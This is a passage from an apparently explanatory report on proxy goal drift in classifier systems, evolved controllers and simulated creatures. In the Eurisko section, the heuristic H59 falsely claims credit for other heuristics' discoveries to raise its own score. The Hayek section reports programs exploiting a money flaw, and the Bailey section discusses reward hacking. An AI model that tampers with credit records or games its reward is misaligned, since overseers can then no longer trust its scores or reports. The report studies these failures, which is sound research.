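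### Parts of the goal that selection cannot see

The score may also fail to measure part of the intended goal. For example, a cleaning robot may need to stop for a child on the stairs, but no trial includes a child. Robots that would stop and robots that would not then have the same expected fitness, so the covariance between stopping and fitness is zero except by chance, leaving only the transmission term.

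That term can do damage by itself. If 2 per cent of copies in each generation lose the ability to stop, and none regain it, fewer than half of the robots will have it after 35 generations. A general argument for hidden drift therefore needs four premises. First, the scoring must leave out some situations that matter. Second, copying errors must be able to change behaviour in those situations. Third, the errors must do harm more often than they repair it, which is plausible if there are many more ways to fail the designer than to serve them. Fourth, there must be enough rounds of copying for the harm to accumulate.

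The weak point is that selection still acts on all scored behavior. A robot that becomes generally careless will also do badly in the trials, and the program will discard it. A flawed robot persists only if it goes wrong in the unscored situations and stays good in all the scored ones, and that combination may be as narrow a target as being good everywhere. The same objection applies to the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed for AI systems. Hidden misalignment is as specific a target as alignment, so there is no obvious reason for random change to produce it more easily.

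How much protection this offers depends on how the learner stores its behaviour. Suppose a robot has a separate rule for each of its eight possible sensor readings and the trials use only six of them. If one rule is changed at random, there is a one in four chance that the trials never use it, so harmful changes can easily build up without affecting the score. In the maze controllers, each of the 16 numbers helps determine the robot's steps throughout its journey, so a harmful change to one is likely to lower the trial score too. To fail only in unscored situations, such a controller would need some way to tell them from scored ones.

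The loss of an unscored ability is proxy goal drift when using the ability lowers the score. Loss through copying errors alone does not count, because it would continue even if the program chose parents at random. A robot that never checks for children, for example, may finish its rounds slightly faster. If speed raises the score, the covariance between fitness and the intended goal becomes negative. With a 1 per cent fitness advantage, robots of this kind will grow from 1 per cent of the population to a majority in about 460 generations.

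## Drift within a set of competing rules

When a program breeds individual rules, each rule's fitness is a proxy for the rule's contribution to the whole system, which is the difference between what the system earns with the rule and without it. Measuring this difference would require running the system again without each rule in turn, and repeating those runs whenever the population changed. Classifier systems instead estimate a rule's usefulness from what happens when it acts. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown (2011) argue in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins* that designing this estimate has always been the central difficulty for Michigan-style systems. Assigning credit is much simpler in Pittsburgh-style systems.

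### Strength and the bucket brigade

The classic estimate is strength. Each time a rule acts and a reward *r* follows, the system updates the rule's strength *s* by

$$s \leftarrow s+\beta\,(r-s)$$

where β is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With β = 0.2, a rule that starts at zero and always earns 1000 moves to 200, then 360, then 488, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each time. If the reward varies, strength settles around its average. Strength therefore estimates how much reward follows the rule's action, which can differ greatly from how much the rule adds. A rule that acts only where rewards are high will be strong even if other rules would have earned the same there.

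Holland's bucket brigade extends this estimate to rules that never earn a reward directly, by having each rule pass its bid to the rule before it in the chain. If each bid is a fraction β of the bidding rule's strength, a rule of strength *s* in the middle of a chain loses β*s* and gains β*s*′, where *s*′ is the strength of the next rule. Its new strength is *s* + β(*s*′ − *s*), which is the same update with *s*′ in place of the reward.

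Suppose three rules act in a fixed order, the last one earns 1000, all start with zero strength, and β is again 0.2. After the first trial, the last rule has a strength of 200 and the others are still at zero. On the second trial, the last rule bids 40, which gives the middle rule its first credit. On the third trial, the middle rule bids 8, and credit reaches the first rule. After many trials, all three have a strength of 1000.

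In a chain of ten rules, all ten would also end at 1000, so a rule that begins a long detour becomes as strong as one that begins the direct route. Stewart Wilson found this problem in 1985 in a program that moved a simulated animal across a grid to food. Bull quotes his remark that the system had "nothing which preferentially reinforces the most expeditious classifiers". Wilson first divided strength by an estimate of the steps remaining. In a later system, ZCS, he multiplied the strength passed back at each step by a discount factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.7, the strengths in the three-rule chain settle at 490, 700 and 1000. Discounting favours short routes, but it also makes a rule weaker the further it acts from the reward, however necessary the rule is, and this unevenness helps a different kind of bad rule.

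### A strong overgeneral rule

Suppose the cleaning robot meets dirty and clean floors equally often. It receives a reward of 1000 for vacuuming a dirty floor, 200 for driving on from a clean one, and nothing for doing the wrong thing. The reward has no flaw, since the right action always gets a higher reward than the wrong one. With two rules, "if dirty, vacuum" and "if clean, drive on", the robot averages 600 per floor.

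Now a mutation replaces the dirt bit in the first rule's condition with a wildcard, which produces the rule "always vacuum". It earns 1000 on dirty floors and nothing on clean ones. If the robot tries both actions equally often while it learns, and updates every rule that recommended the action taken, this rule's strength settles at 500. On a clean floor, it outbids a correct rule whose strength is only 200. If it wins every time, the robot's average falls from 600 to 500, so the rule's contribution is −100 despite its high strength.

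The genetic algorithm then makes the damage permanent. It picks parents in proportion to strength, so it copies "always vacuum" 2.5 times as often as the correct rule, "if clean, drive on". It also deletes rules with a probability inversely related to strength, so the correct rule is 2.5 times as likely to be deleted. Mutation keeps producing new overgeneral rules, because the strongest rule is one mutation away from "always vacuum" and is picked as a parent most often. A robot that starts with both correct rules and ends up vacuuming clean floors has undergone proxy goal drift, even though its reward matched what the designer wanted throughout.

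Holland's bids also rise with the share of the condition that is not wildcards, which gives specific rules some protection. But if the robot has six sensor bits and "always vacuum" leaves only one of them open, its bid falls by only a sixth, to that of a fully specific rule with a strength of 417. "Always vacuum" would have to specify less than 40 per cent of its condition before a fully specific "if clean, drive on" could match its bid.

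How the system picks winners matters more. If it uses a lottery weighted by strength and updates only the winner, "always vacuum" often loses dirty floors to the stronger specialist, and its strength settles at about 270 instead of 500, still above the correct rule's 200. The robot vacuums 57 per cent of clean floors, and its average reward is about 543. If the highest bid always wins, "always vacuum" acts only on clean floors while the specialist exists. It gets no reward there, so its strength soon falls below the correct rule's.

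### When strong overgeneral rules arise

A rule of this kind is called a strong overgeneral. In *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, Kovacs, Worthy and Spears (2001) describe such rules as a critical weakness of traditional Michigan-style systems. They set out the minimal conditions for strong overgenerals and show that these rules depend on the reward function. The robot's case is close to the smallest possible, because a rule needs at least two states to be overgeneral and at least two actions to be wrong.

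The dependence on reward is easy to derive for two equally common states. Let the correct action pay *a* in the first state and *b* in the second, and let the overgeneral rule's mistake in the second state pay *w*. The overgeneral rule averages (*a* + *w*)/2, which exceeds *b* exactly when

$$a-b>b-w$$

The rule is therefore stronger than the correct one whenever the difference between the two states' rewards is larger than the reward lost through the mistake. For the robot, the difference is 800 and the mistake loses 200. If driving on from a clean floor also earned a reward of 1000, the difference would be zero, and "always vacuum" at 500 would lose to both correct rules. The two states need not be equally common. If only a quarter of the floors were dirty, "always vacuum" would still average 250, more than the 200 for driving on from a clean floor.

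Kovacs calls a reward function biased when correct actions in different states earn different rewards. In a task where every action gets an immediate reward, a designer can remove the bias by rewarding all correct actions equally, though the designer may have good reasons to give larger rewards in the cases that matter most. *Strength or Accuracy?* (Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues, 2000) discusses such reasons. It also shows that the value function, which gives the discounted future reward of each action in each state, is biased in any non-trivial task with several steps, whatever the designer does.

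Discounting in a maze is an example. With a final reward of 1000 and γ = 0.7, the correct last step is worth 1000 and the correct step two moves earlier is worth 490. Stepping backwards at that earlier point adds two moves, so it is worth 240. A rule that takes the right last step but steps backwards two moves earlier averages 620, more than the 490 for the correct earlier step. The discount that Wilson introduced to penalize detours therefore makes the genetic algorithm favor some of them.

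In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, Kovacs (2004) attributes the poor performance of strength-based systems on some fairly simple tasks to these rules. His analysis is qualitative because it relies on what he calls an extreme simplification of the classifier system. It shows which kinds of rule can thrive under which rewards, but it cannot predict how often they will take over a working system.

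### XCS and fitness from accurate prediction

Holland's earliest program, which he and Judith Reitman presented in 1978, had some protection against overgeneral rules. It sharply cut a rule's predicted reward whenever the actual reward fell short, as it would have for "always vacuum" on every clean floor. Holland's standard architecture of 1980 instead credited rules for their average results. Bull suggests that, with hindsight, this was perhaps the most significant change between the two systems.

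Wilson returned to accuracy in 1995 with XCS. Each rule keeps a prediction *p* of its reward and an average error ε, and the system updates both whenever the rule belongs to the action set, meaning the matching rules that recommend the action taken. The error moves toward the latest |*r* − *p*|, and the prediction moves toward *r*. XCS then converts the error into an accuracy κ:

$$\kappa=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\varepsilon<\varepsilon_0\\[2pt] \alpha\,(\varepsilon/\varepsilon_0)^{-\nu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

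Errors below the tolerance ε₀ do not reduce a rule's accuracy. Above ε₀, accuracy falls steeply as error grows, with an exponent ν that is typically 5. XCS then divides each rule's accuracy by the total accuracy of all rules in its action set and moves the rule's fitness toward the result.

The table gives the settled values for the robot's rules with ε₀ = 10, α = 0.1 and ν = 5. A strength-based system would use the prediction column as the fitness.

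| Rule | Prediction | Average error | Accuracy κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| If dirty, vacuum | 1000 | 0 | 1 |
| If clean, drive on | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| Always vacuum | 500 | 500 | 0.00000000032 |
| If clean, vacuum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rule "always vacuum" predicts a reward of 500 and is off by 500 every time. On dirty floors, it shares an action set with "if dirty, vacuum" and gets almost none of the fitness.

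On clean floors the outcome depends on the last rule in the table, which recommends a useless action, vacuuming, and accurately predicts that it will earn nothing. XCS estimates the value of each action by averaging the predictions of the rules that recommend it, weighted by fitness. With the last rule present, the estimate for vacuuming is close to zero, and the robot drives on. If that rule is missing, "always vacuum" is alone in its action set. Its relative accuracy is then 1 despite its large error, so the estimate for vacuuming is 500 and the robot vacuums the clean floor.

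XCS therefore needs accurate rules for bad actions as well as good ones. Wilson's *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* reports that the system's population tends toward a complete map from inputs and actions to payoffs. The missing rule is also easy to find, because it is one mutation away from "always vacuum" and the genetic algorithm breeds rules from the same action set. However, learning a full map takes time. Bull reports that UCS, a variant for tasks where the correct answer is known, keeps only the rules with high payoffs and learned faster than XCS on several benchmarks.

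XCS tends to produce rules that are as general as accuracy allows, even though its fitness formula doesn't reward generality. Wilson attributes this to more general rules appearing in more action sets and so getting more chances to breed. Martin Butz and colleagues calculated this pressure for a random population. If a fraction *s* of the symbols in all conditions are not wildcards, the fraction in an average action set is *s*/(2 − *s*). For example, if half the symbols in the population are specified, only a third of those in an average action set are. Breeding within action sets therefore pushes rules toward overgenerality, which fitness must counteract.

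That makes the shape of the accuracy function important. Kovacs and colleagues traced three versions. Wilson's first, unpublished version gave the same low accuracy to every rule whose error exceeded the tolerance, so the genetic algorithm could not favor nearly accurate rules over very inaccurate ones. In the second, accuracy fell exponentially as error grew. Wilson replaced it because rules far from the reward have small predictions and therefore small errors, and the exponential gave these rules nearly equal accuracies. In the present version, doubling the error always divides accuracy by 2^ν.

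UCS bases a rule's fitness on the share of cases it classifies correctly, raised to the power ν. In an experiment on a standard test with 11 input bits, accuracy on the training cases never rose above its starting level with ν = 5 but reached 100 per cent with ν of 10 or more. A higher exponent makes selection favour accurate rules more strongly, without changing how the rules rank. A rule that is right 90 per cent of the time has 90 per cent of a perfect rule's fitness when ν is 1 but 35 per cent when ν is 10.

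### Overgeneral rules that XCS favours

Accuracy is still a proxy for contribution, and it fails when some rewards are noisier than others. Kovacs (2004) showed how to construct "fit overgeneral rules" by giving the reward a different variance in different states. These rules do well in XCS but not in a strength-based counterpart.

Suppose half of the robot's floors are wood and half are carpet. Sweeping always earns a reward of 170 on either floor. Scrubbing always earns 100 on wood, but on carpet it earns 400 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 200. The robot should sweep wood and scrub carpet.

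The correct rule "if carpet, scrub" predicts 200 and is off by 200 every time. The rule "always scrub" predicts 150 and is off by 50 on wood and by an average of 200 on carpet, for an overall error of 125. With ν = 5, its accuracy is about ten times that of the correct rule, since (200/125)⁵ ≈ 10. "Always scrub" therefore dominates the action set for scrubbing carpet and pulls the estimate for that action below 160, so the robot sweeps the carpet for 170. A strength-based system would rank "if carpet, scrub" highest, at 200.

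Fitness based on strength is misleading when average rewards differ between states, and fitness based on accuracy is misleading when the variance of rewards differs. Bull notes that a 2005 study found that ZCS, which uses strength, did better than XCS, which uses accuracy, in some classes of noisy task. But the problem with strength is more common in practice. Noise gives overgeneral rules high fitness only when it is uneven, whereas average rewards are uneven in almost any task with several steps.

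### Eurisko

Unlike the systems in the previous examples, which record each reward correctly, Eurisko had a rule that tampered with the record. Douglas Lenat developed this discovery program at Stanford from 1976. Its rules, called heuristics, proposed new concepts and conjectures in fields from set theory to naval fleet design, and some created new heuristics. Each concept and heuristic had a number called Worth, with a maximum of 1000. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* gives the example of a weapon in a fleet game whose Worth started at 500 and sank to 100 as it proved less useful. The program also kept track of which heuristic deserved credit for what. A run log from March includes tasks with tags such as "CreditTo H7" (Lenat, 1981).

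One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that his team examined it excitedly but at first could not understand what it was doing so well. They monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its high Worth reflected discoveries that other heuristics had made.

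Lenat found this type of fault hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually protected a small amount of code so that the rest of the program could not modify it. This keeps rules from editing the credit record, but it would not fix "always vacuum", whose strength is an accurate average of real rewards. H59 is also not good evidence of long-term drift, because it is a single anecdote and Lenat's team found the cause by looking at one suspicious rule.

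### Property rights among rules

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, attribute the failures of both Eurisko and Holland's classifier systems to a lack of enforced property rights, which lets rules gain credit while harming the whole system. In Holland's system, many rules can be active at once and usually share the reward, so any rule can gain credit by being active when the reward arrives, whatever its action does to the result. Baum and Durdanovic compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a resource that nobody owns.

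Their own system, Hayek, is an economy of small programs, each with its own wealth. Before each move, every program bids for control of the whole simulated world, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, makes its move, and then keeps any reward from the world as well as the next owner's payment. Rich programs create mutated offspring, and the system removes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

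The design follows three principles. Each thing of value belongs to a program, every trade is voluntary, and no trade creates or destroys money. Payments between programs therefore cancel out, so the population as a whole can gain only what the world pays. A new program can profit by increasing that amount or by taking money from programs that overpay, which then go broke. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* made a similar claim for his first version, in which a new agent could enter the market only if it had greater expected utility than its direct competitors.

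In the robot's world, a program that bids 300 on every floor and always vacuums can profit at first, because it earns 500 on average and outbids any program whose only income is 200 from each clean floor. A program that vacuums only dirty floors can bid 400 for them and still do well. Once it appears, the first program wins only clean floors, pays 300 for each, earns nothing, and goes broke.

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle in which it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks using three other stacks, and rewarded it only for a complete copy. It learned to solve almost all random problems with goal stacks of 200 blocks, while the other methods they tried or surveyed could handle at most eight. They then deliberately broke Hayek's principles. When a flaw let programs create money, the population learned to exploit it instead of solving the puzzles. When money leaked out too fast,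 the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. When they replaced the strict auction with the lottery used in ZCS, Hayek never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with a built-in count of correctly placed blocks.

These comparisons are stronger evidence than the contest with other methods because they change one feature of the same system. They also agree with the arithmetic of the robot example, where a lottery preserved the overgeneral rule and a strict auction removed it. The argument assumes, however, that unprofitable programs disappear before they do much damage, and Baum and Durdanovic found that newly created programs often caused failures. Stability also requires each program's successor to bid more, on average, than the program itself did, which rules out many solutions that a human could write. Property rights also affect only the proxy inside the system,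 so they don't prevent Hayek from efficiently maximizing the wrong reward.

### Selection on whole rule sets

Pittsburgh-style systems avoid the internal proxy by scoring the complete set of rules, just as experiments with evolved cellular automata score a complete rule table. One case shows that a strange result under such a score need not be a failure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that Babak Hodjat tested the distributed evolution platform EC-Star on the multiplexer problem, in which some input bits form an address and the correct output is the data bit at that address. *Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2023) uses the same platform and problem, and describes each candidate as a set of rules.

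EC-Star produced solutions that the experimenters thought had too few rules to be correct. They suspected a bug in the fitness calculation and tested one solution on every possible input, but it got every case right. When they inspected the code, they found that the rules relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

In the smallest multiplexer, which has one address bit followed by two data bits, ordering the rules reduces the number needed. Without an order, four rules cover all cases: 00# gives 0, 01# gives 1, 1#0 gives 0 and 1#1 gives 1. If the engine goes down a list and stops at the first match, three are enough: 01# gives 1, 1#1 gives 1, and ### gives 0. On its own, ### is as overgeneral as a rule can be and is wrong on half of all inputs. At the end of the list it is always right, because the earlier rules match every input whose answer is 1. A system would therefore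 breed ### out if it scored the rule alone, but keep it if it scored the whole set.

Whether EC-Star's solution departed from the intended goal depends on what the experimenters wanted. If they wanted correct outputs, the exhaustive test proves that it succeeded completely. They may also have wanted rules that a person could read one at a time or move to a different engine, but the score did not measure either quality. H59 and the EC-Star rules both used a feature of the surrounding program that its builders had overlooked, but only the EC-Star rules did the job that the score was supposed to measure.

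### Evolutionary rule-based learning in 2025 and 2026

Systems increasingly select both single rules and whole rule sets. Schönberner and colleagues report that HEROS, the two-phase system mentioned earlier, beat an established rule learner, ExSTraCS 2.0, on noisy classification data, in some cases with a population one-tenth the size, but did worse on three of five multiplexer tasks. Another recent system, EVOTER, evolves complete rule sets and can run the first rule that matches, which makes evaluation order a deliberate part of the design. Two-phase systems rely less on single-rule fitness, but Schönberner and colleagues do not consider them fully established.

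Much of the work still builds on XCS, with mixed results. The survey describes a test by Steinberger and colleagues on 51 problems from five reinforcement-learning benchmarks. XCS was competitive on the simpler problems and robust to noise, but it failed completely on two of the benchmarks. Schönberner and Tomforde switched off the genetic algorithm in a version of XCS whose rules use small neural networks to make predictions. In multi-step tasks, the system performed as well or better with rules it had created at random to cover its inputs. As in Kovacs and Kerber's earlier test with random rules, a good overall score did not show that selection had found good rules.

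Researchers also study ambiguous inputs, as in mazes where two places look identical to the sensors but require different actions. Any rule that matches one place also matches the other, and no condition on the current input can restrict it to just one. Łabędzki and Unold tested several systems on 26 mazes and found that even the most advanced could not fully separate such places in complex mazes. They suggest adding memory.

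Only three of the survey's 63 papers fall under theory and meta-analysis, and Schönberner and colleagues remark that theoretical research seems to have dwindled. The three papers concern the link to probabilistic models, the compression of large populations, and a simpler description of XCS. The main analysis of strong and fit overgeneral rules is therefore still the one Kovacs published between 2000 and 2004, which covers much simpler systems than those now in use.

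*Economy of Minds* revives Baum's economy with language models in place of small programs. Its agents share one fixed language model but have different prompts, which determine when each agent is eligible to act and what it does. Each agent has a bid and a stock of wealth. Auctions select actions and assign credit within an episode, and the population evolves between episodes. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* lists applications in mathematics, finance, scientific research and hardware design. Unlike the single agents that lose track of an assignment, these populations undergo selection on a score, so proxy goal drift can occur whenever an agent's wealth is a poor guide to its contribution.

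## Goals that evolve inside the learner

A learner that changes its behaviour during its life needs some internal measure of which changes are improvements. The rules of a classifier system and the controllers in the maze have no such measure, and so have no goals of their own in any strong sense. If selection builds the measure, the system contains two scores: fitness, which determines which learners leave copies, and the inherited measure, which determines what each learner comes to do. These scores can differ even when fitness is exactly what the designer wants.

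### Why fitness makes a poor goal for a single learner

Fitness gives little guidance about single actions, because it arrives late and depends on everything an organism did. Suppose that eating a certain fruit raises an animal's expected number of offspring from 2.00 to 2.01, and that the actual number has a variance of 2. An observer would have to compare about 160,000 lifetimes with the fruit and 160,000 without it to detect the difference at twice its standard error, so no animal can learn the fruit's effect on fitness from its own life.

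A large population can still adapt to the difference. Animals born with a taste for the fruit have a 0.5 per cent fitness advantage, enough to take them from 1 per cent of the population to a majority in about 920 generations. After that, each animal gets an immediate signal at every bite.

Turney concludes in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that no organism can have the goal of maximizing its inclusive fitness, because it is too difficult to work out whether a given action contributes to that fitness. (Inclusive fitness also counts an organism's effect on the reproduction of its relatives.) Organisms instead have simpler goals, such as seeking sweet, fatty food. How well these goals substitute for fitness depends on the environment.

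Some of these goals must be inborn. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can make an animal better adapted only if the animal has an innate way to evaluate how its actions affect its reproductive fitness. Pain is one such evaluation, because many things that damage an animal also hurt. An animal could learn some of its evaluations, but it would need another evaluation to guide that learning, so at least one must come from evolution.

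The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a related conclusion in *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), using a model in which nature designs an agent's preferences to maximize its fitness. An agent born with a correct understanding of how its actions lead to offspring would need to value only offspring. If its inborn understanding is imperfect, it does better when it also values intermediate goods, such as food, for their own sake, because these preferences make up for knowledge it lacks.

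*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, 2009) tested the idea on simulated learners. In one experiment, an animal lives on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. The researchers trained a new learner with each of many reward functions and compared the learners' fitness. The best reward functions also favoured not being thirsty, although thirst was not part of the fitness measure. A learner with a short life benefits from a reward for drinking because it may otherwise take too long to discover that drinking makes eating possible.

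A learned goal that differs from fitness is therefore not a defect in itself. Turney describes a program that deliberately uses this difference to learn to classify cases at low cost, which is harder than learning to classify them accurately. Each learner in the population builds decision trees and aims only at accuracy, but its fitness depends on the cost of its classifications. The learner's biases are set by a string of bits, which evolves. A medical classifier might be most accurate if it ordered every available test, but selection could favour biases that lead it toward cheap ones. This works as long as selection continues to correct for the costs that the learners' own goal leaves out.

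### An inherited evaluation network

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. In their artificial world, no teacher marks actions as right or wrong, and the only sure sign of failure is death. Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move and changes as the agent learns. The evaluation network turns the same information into a single number that rates how good the situation is. This network stays fixed for life, so it serves as the agent's innate goal.

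The original paper gave few of its settings and no learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the experiment with a full specification in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents live on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. An agent sees up to four cells in each of four directions and senses its own health and energy. Each move uses 0.3 units of energy, and a plant restores up to 100. Each carnivore attack removes a tenth of full health, but carnivores cannot see an agent in a tree. Agents die when health or energy reaches zero, and those with enough energy can reproduce.

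After each move, the agent compares its evaluation of the new situation with that of the previous one. If the evaluation rose, the learning rule makes the last action more likely in that kind of situation, and if it fell, less likely. The size of the change has no effect. The agent may repeat this update up to 20 times.

A plant three cells to the north registers as 0.67 in the agent's input, and a plant two cells away as 0.83. If the evaluation network gives a positive weight to plants in the north, a step toward the plant raises the evaluation, and the agent learns to approach. If a mutation gives carnivores a positive weight too, the same learning rule trains the agent to walk toward carnivores, and that weight stays fixed for the agent's whole life.

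### Learning and evolution, alone and together

Ackley and Littman found that populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone. As Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out, Ackley and Littman reported no confidence intervals or significance tests. The reconstruction includes both, using 4,000 trials for each kind of agent and a limit of 2,000 steps per trial. The table shows how long populations lasted on average, with the share that reached the limit in brackets. The "rule list" agents are a new variant.

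| Agents | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 steps (12.0%) | 1,277 steps (22.6%) |
| Learning only | 1,015 steps (8.7%) | 1,149 steps (13.8%) |
| Evolution only | 837 steps (2.3%) | 1,013 steps (6.4%) |
| Fixed weights, no learning or evolution | 905 steps (3.3%) | Not tested |

Agents that moved at random, with no controller at all, lasted 864 steps.

Agents that both learned and evolved again lasted longest, but evolution contributed little in these short runs. Neural agents that evolved without learning did worse than agents that moved at random. Agents that learned without evolving did much better, although selection had never shaped the evaluations that guided their learning. They outlasted agents with fixed weights by 109 steps, and adding evolution gained only another 61. Well-adapted inherited goals cannot explain the 109-step gain, and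 the experiment does not establish what caused it.

The rule-list agents replace both networks with two ordered rules, each with a soft condition. The first rule's condition determines how much that rule influences the action, and the second rule gets a share of the remaining influence. With learning and evolution, these agents survived 202 steps longer than the neural ones (95 per cent confidence interval 180 to 223). Even rule-list agents that only learned outlasted neural agents that both learned and evolved, so the form of the learner affected survival more than evolution did, at least over 2,000 steps. Survival times do not show whether the inherited goals were getting better or worse.

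### How good instincts can hide bad goals

In a separate case study, Ackley and Littman ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. It thrived for a long time and then died out. They link its long survival to the Baldwin effect and its extinction to a process they call shielding.

The Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, has two halves, and Turney complains that computer scientists tend to remember only one. First, learning can speed up evolution, because an animal with imperfect instincts can survive by learning what it was not born knowing. Second, because learning is slow, unreliable and sometimes dangerous, selection in a fairly stable environment tends to replace learned behaviour with instinct, although offspring do not directly inherit what their parents learned. An animal born avoiding snakes, for example, is safer than one that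 has to learn about them by trial and error. In Ackley and Littman's world, agents could first learn to approach plants because their evaluation networks rated plants highly. Later generations were born with action networks that already made them approach plants.

Once the behaviour is inborn, the evaluation that used to teach it matters less. An agent with good instincts and a faulty evaluation behaves well at birth and may reproduce before learning spoils its behaviour, so selection can no longer remove the faults efficiently. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe this as shielding, in which a well-adapted action network insulates a maladapted learning network from selection.

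This protection can determine whether the correct evaluation of carnivores survives. Suppose that 1 per cent of copies in each generation lose that evaluation and that none regain it. If agents still have to learn to flee, those with a faulty evaluation might have 20 per cent fewer offspring. The faulty share then settles at 1/20, or 5 per cent, where selection removes faults as fast as mutation adds them. Now suppose that inborn fleeing reduces the loss of offspring to 0.5 per cent. Whatever the faulty share, mutation then adds faults faster than selection can remove them, so the correct evaluation eventually disappears from the population.

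By then every agent learns toward the wrong goal throughout its life. Those that live long enough may unlearn their good instincts. If the environment changes or a mutation damages an instinct, the population also no longer has a correct evaluation to relearn the behaviour from.

This decay, like the loss of unscored abilities through copying errors, is not proxy goal drift, because selection on the evaluations is weak and does not favour the faults. But it would be just as invisible to a designer who watched only the population's survival.

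The evidence that shielding caused the extinction comes from a single population. The 2026 reconstruction could not test this explanation because it was limited to 2,000 steps, while such effects appeared in the original work at three million steps or more. A direct test would be to restore correct evaluations in copies of the late population and compare their survival with that of the unaltered population.

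### Rewards that change from mother to offspring

Ackley and Littman's evaluations could change between generations only when offspring inherited altered genes. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, let experience alter the inherited reward function too. The study simulates creatures called Ents, which eat plants, collect objects, and mate. They live for at most about 200 seconds under the initial settings and act every 0.02 seconds, so a full life contains about 10,000 decisions. Bailey notes that a reward given only for surviving offspring would be too sparse to teach them all the behaviours that reproduction requires.

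At each step an Ent's reward is

$$R=\theta_{\text{food}}f+\theta_{\text{birth}}b+\theta_{\text{pain}}p+\sum_{j=1}^{4}\theta_j\,\Delta C_j$$

where *f* is the food eaten, *b* the number of offspring produced, *p* the pain suffered, and Δ*C*ⱼ the change in the Ent's holding of each of four "currencies", one of which is coins. The coefficients θ determine how much each thing is worth. At the start, food and coins have a coefficient of 0.3 and a birth has a coefficient of 1. The pain coefficient never changes and anchors the others.

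Bailey calls the updating rule RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. An Ent inherits its mother's coefficients and an expectation of how much reward of each kind it should have accumulated by each age. When the Ent becomes a mother, the program compares the Ent's actual total of each kind with the expected total. If a mother aged 90 seconds has collected 12 units of coin reward instead of an expected 10, the program raises both the coin coefficient and the expectation by fixed steps and gives the new values to her offspring. If she has collected less than expected, the program lowers both.

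This is Lamarckian inheritance, the inheritance of acquired traits. Turney expected it to be intractable in most interesting problems because it would require working out which genes could have produced a trait the parent learned. RULE avoids this difficulty because experience alters the same coefficients that offspring inherit.

The update does not depend on whether coins benefited the mother, so a mother who wasted her time on coins still passes on a stronger reward for collecting them. Only differences in the number of births can correct this, since Ents that spend less time on coins tend to leave more offspring. In terms of the Price equation, transmission can raise the coin coefficient while selection lowers it.

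The coefficients also affect behaviour indirectly. Each Ent has its own reward function, but all Ents share one neural network, which trains continuously on their combined experience. Bailey describes the result as a kind of majority vote. RULE therefore does not show what would happen if each individual learned separately from its own inherited goal.

### Tests with coins, vitamins and poison

Coins are useless to the Ents, and collecting them takes time and energy away from eating and mating. In preliminary runs with fixed behaviour, populations survived when up to 30 coins fell every 10 seconds but always collapsed at 50 or more. In the main test, the supply began at 10 and rose steadily, reaching either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds. Runs with surviving populations continued to 20,000 seconds. The table gives the number of populations that survived and, where none did, the average time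 of collapse.

| What could change | Slower rise in coins | Faster rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) |
| Genes | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) |
| Behaviour, by learning | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) |
| Behaviour and genes | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) |

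Learning with fixed rewards delayed the collapse but never prevented it. An Ent that skipped some coins could have lived longer and earned more total reward, but the Ents did not learn to do this before their populations died. With RULE, the average coin coefficient fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

The first row of the table also matters for the definition of drift. Populations whose behaviour was frozen collapsed too, and sooner than those that kept learning, so continued selection on a bad reward did not kill them. Their reward for coins was harmless while coins were scarce but became harmful when the environment changed. This is the same mismatch described earlier for the robots that follow a relocated lamp.

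The genes in this study control bodily traits such as size, lifespan and energy reserves. When these genes evolved alongside the rewards, populations died out if coins increased quickly. Bailey suggests that harmful genetic variation reduced the stressed populations before RULE could adjust their rewards. When coins increased more slowly, the surviving populations grew to the largest size in the study, and their Ents became smaller and shorter-lived. By the end, these populations were collecting coins about as fast as the supply allowed, without collapsing.

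Bailey considers whether this is reward hacking, in which a learner gets reward in ways that defeat the reward's purpose. In principle, training could lead the Ents to act in ways that raise their own reward coefficients. The control runs, which had a constant supply of coins, showed no systematic increase in these coefficients. Bailey prefers the term "reward co-operation", since the population both survived and earned a great deal of coin reward, but leaves open whether a more complex environment would offer more ways to exploit the process.

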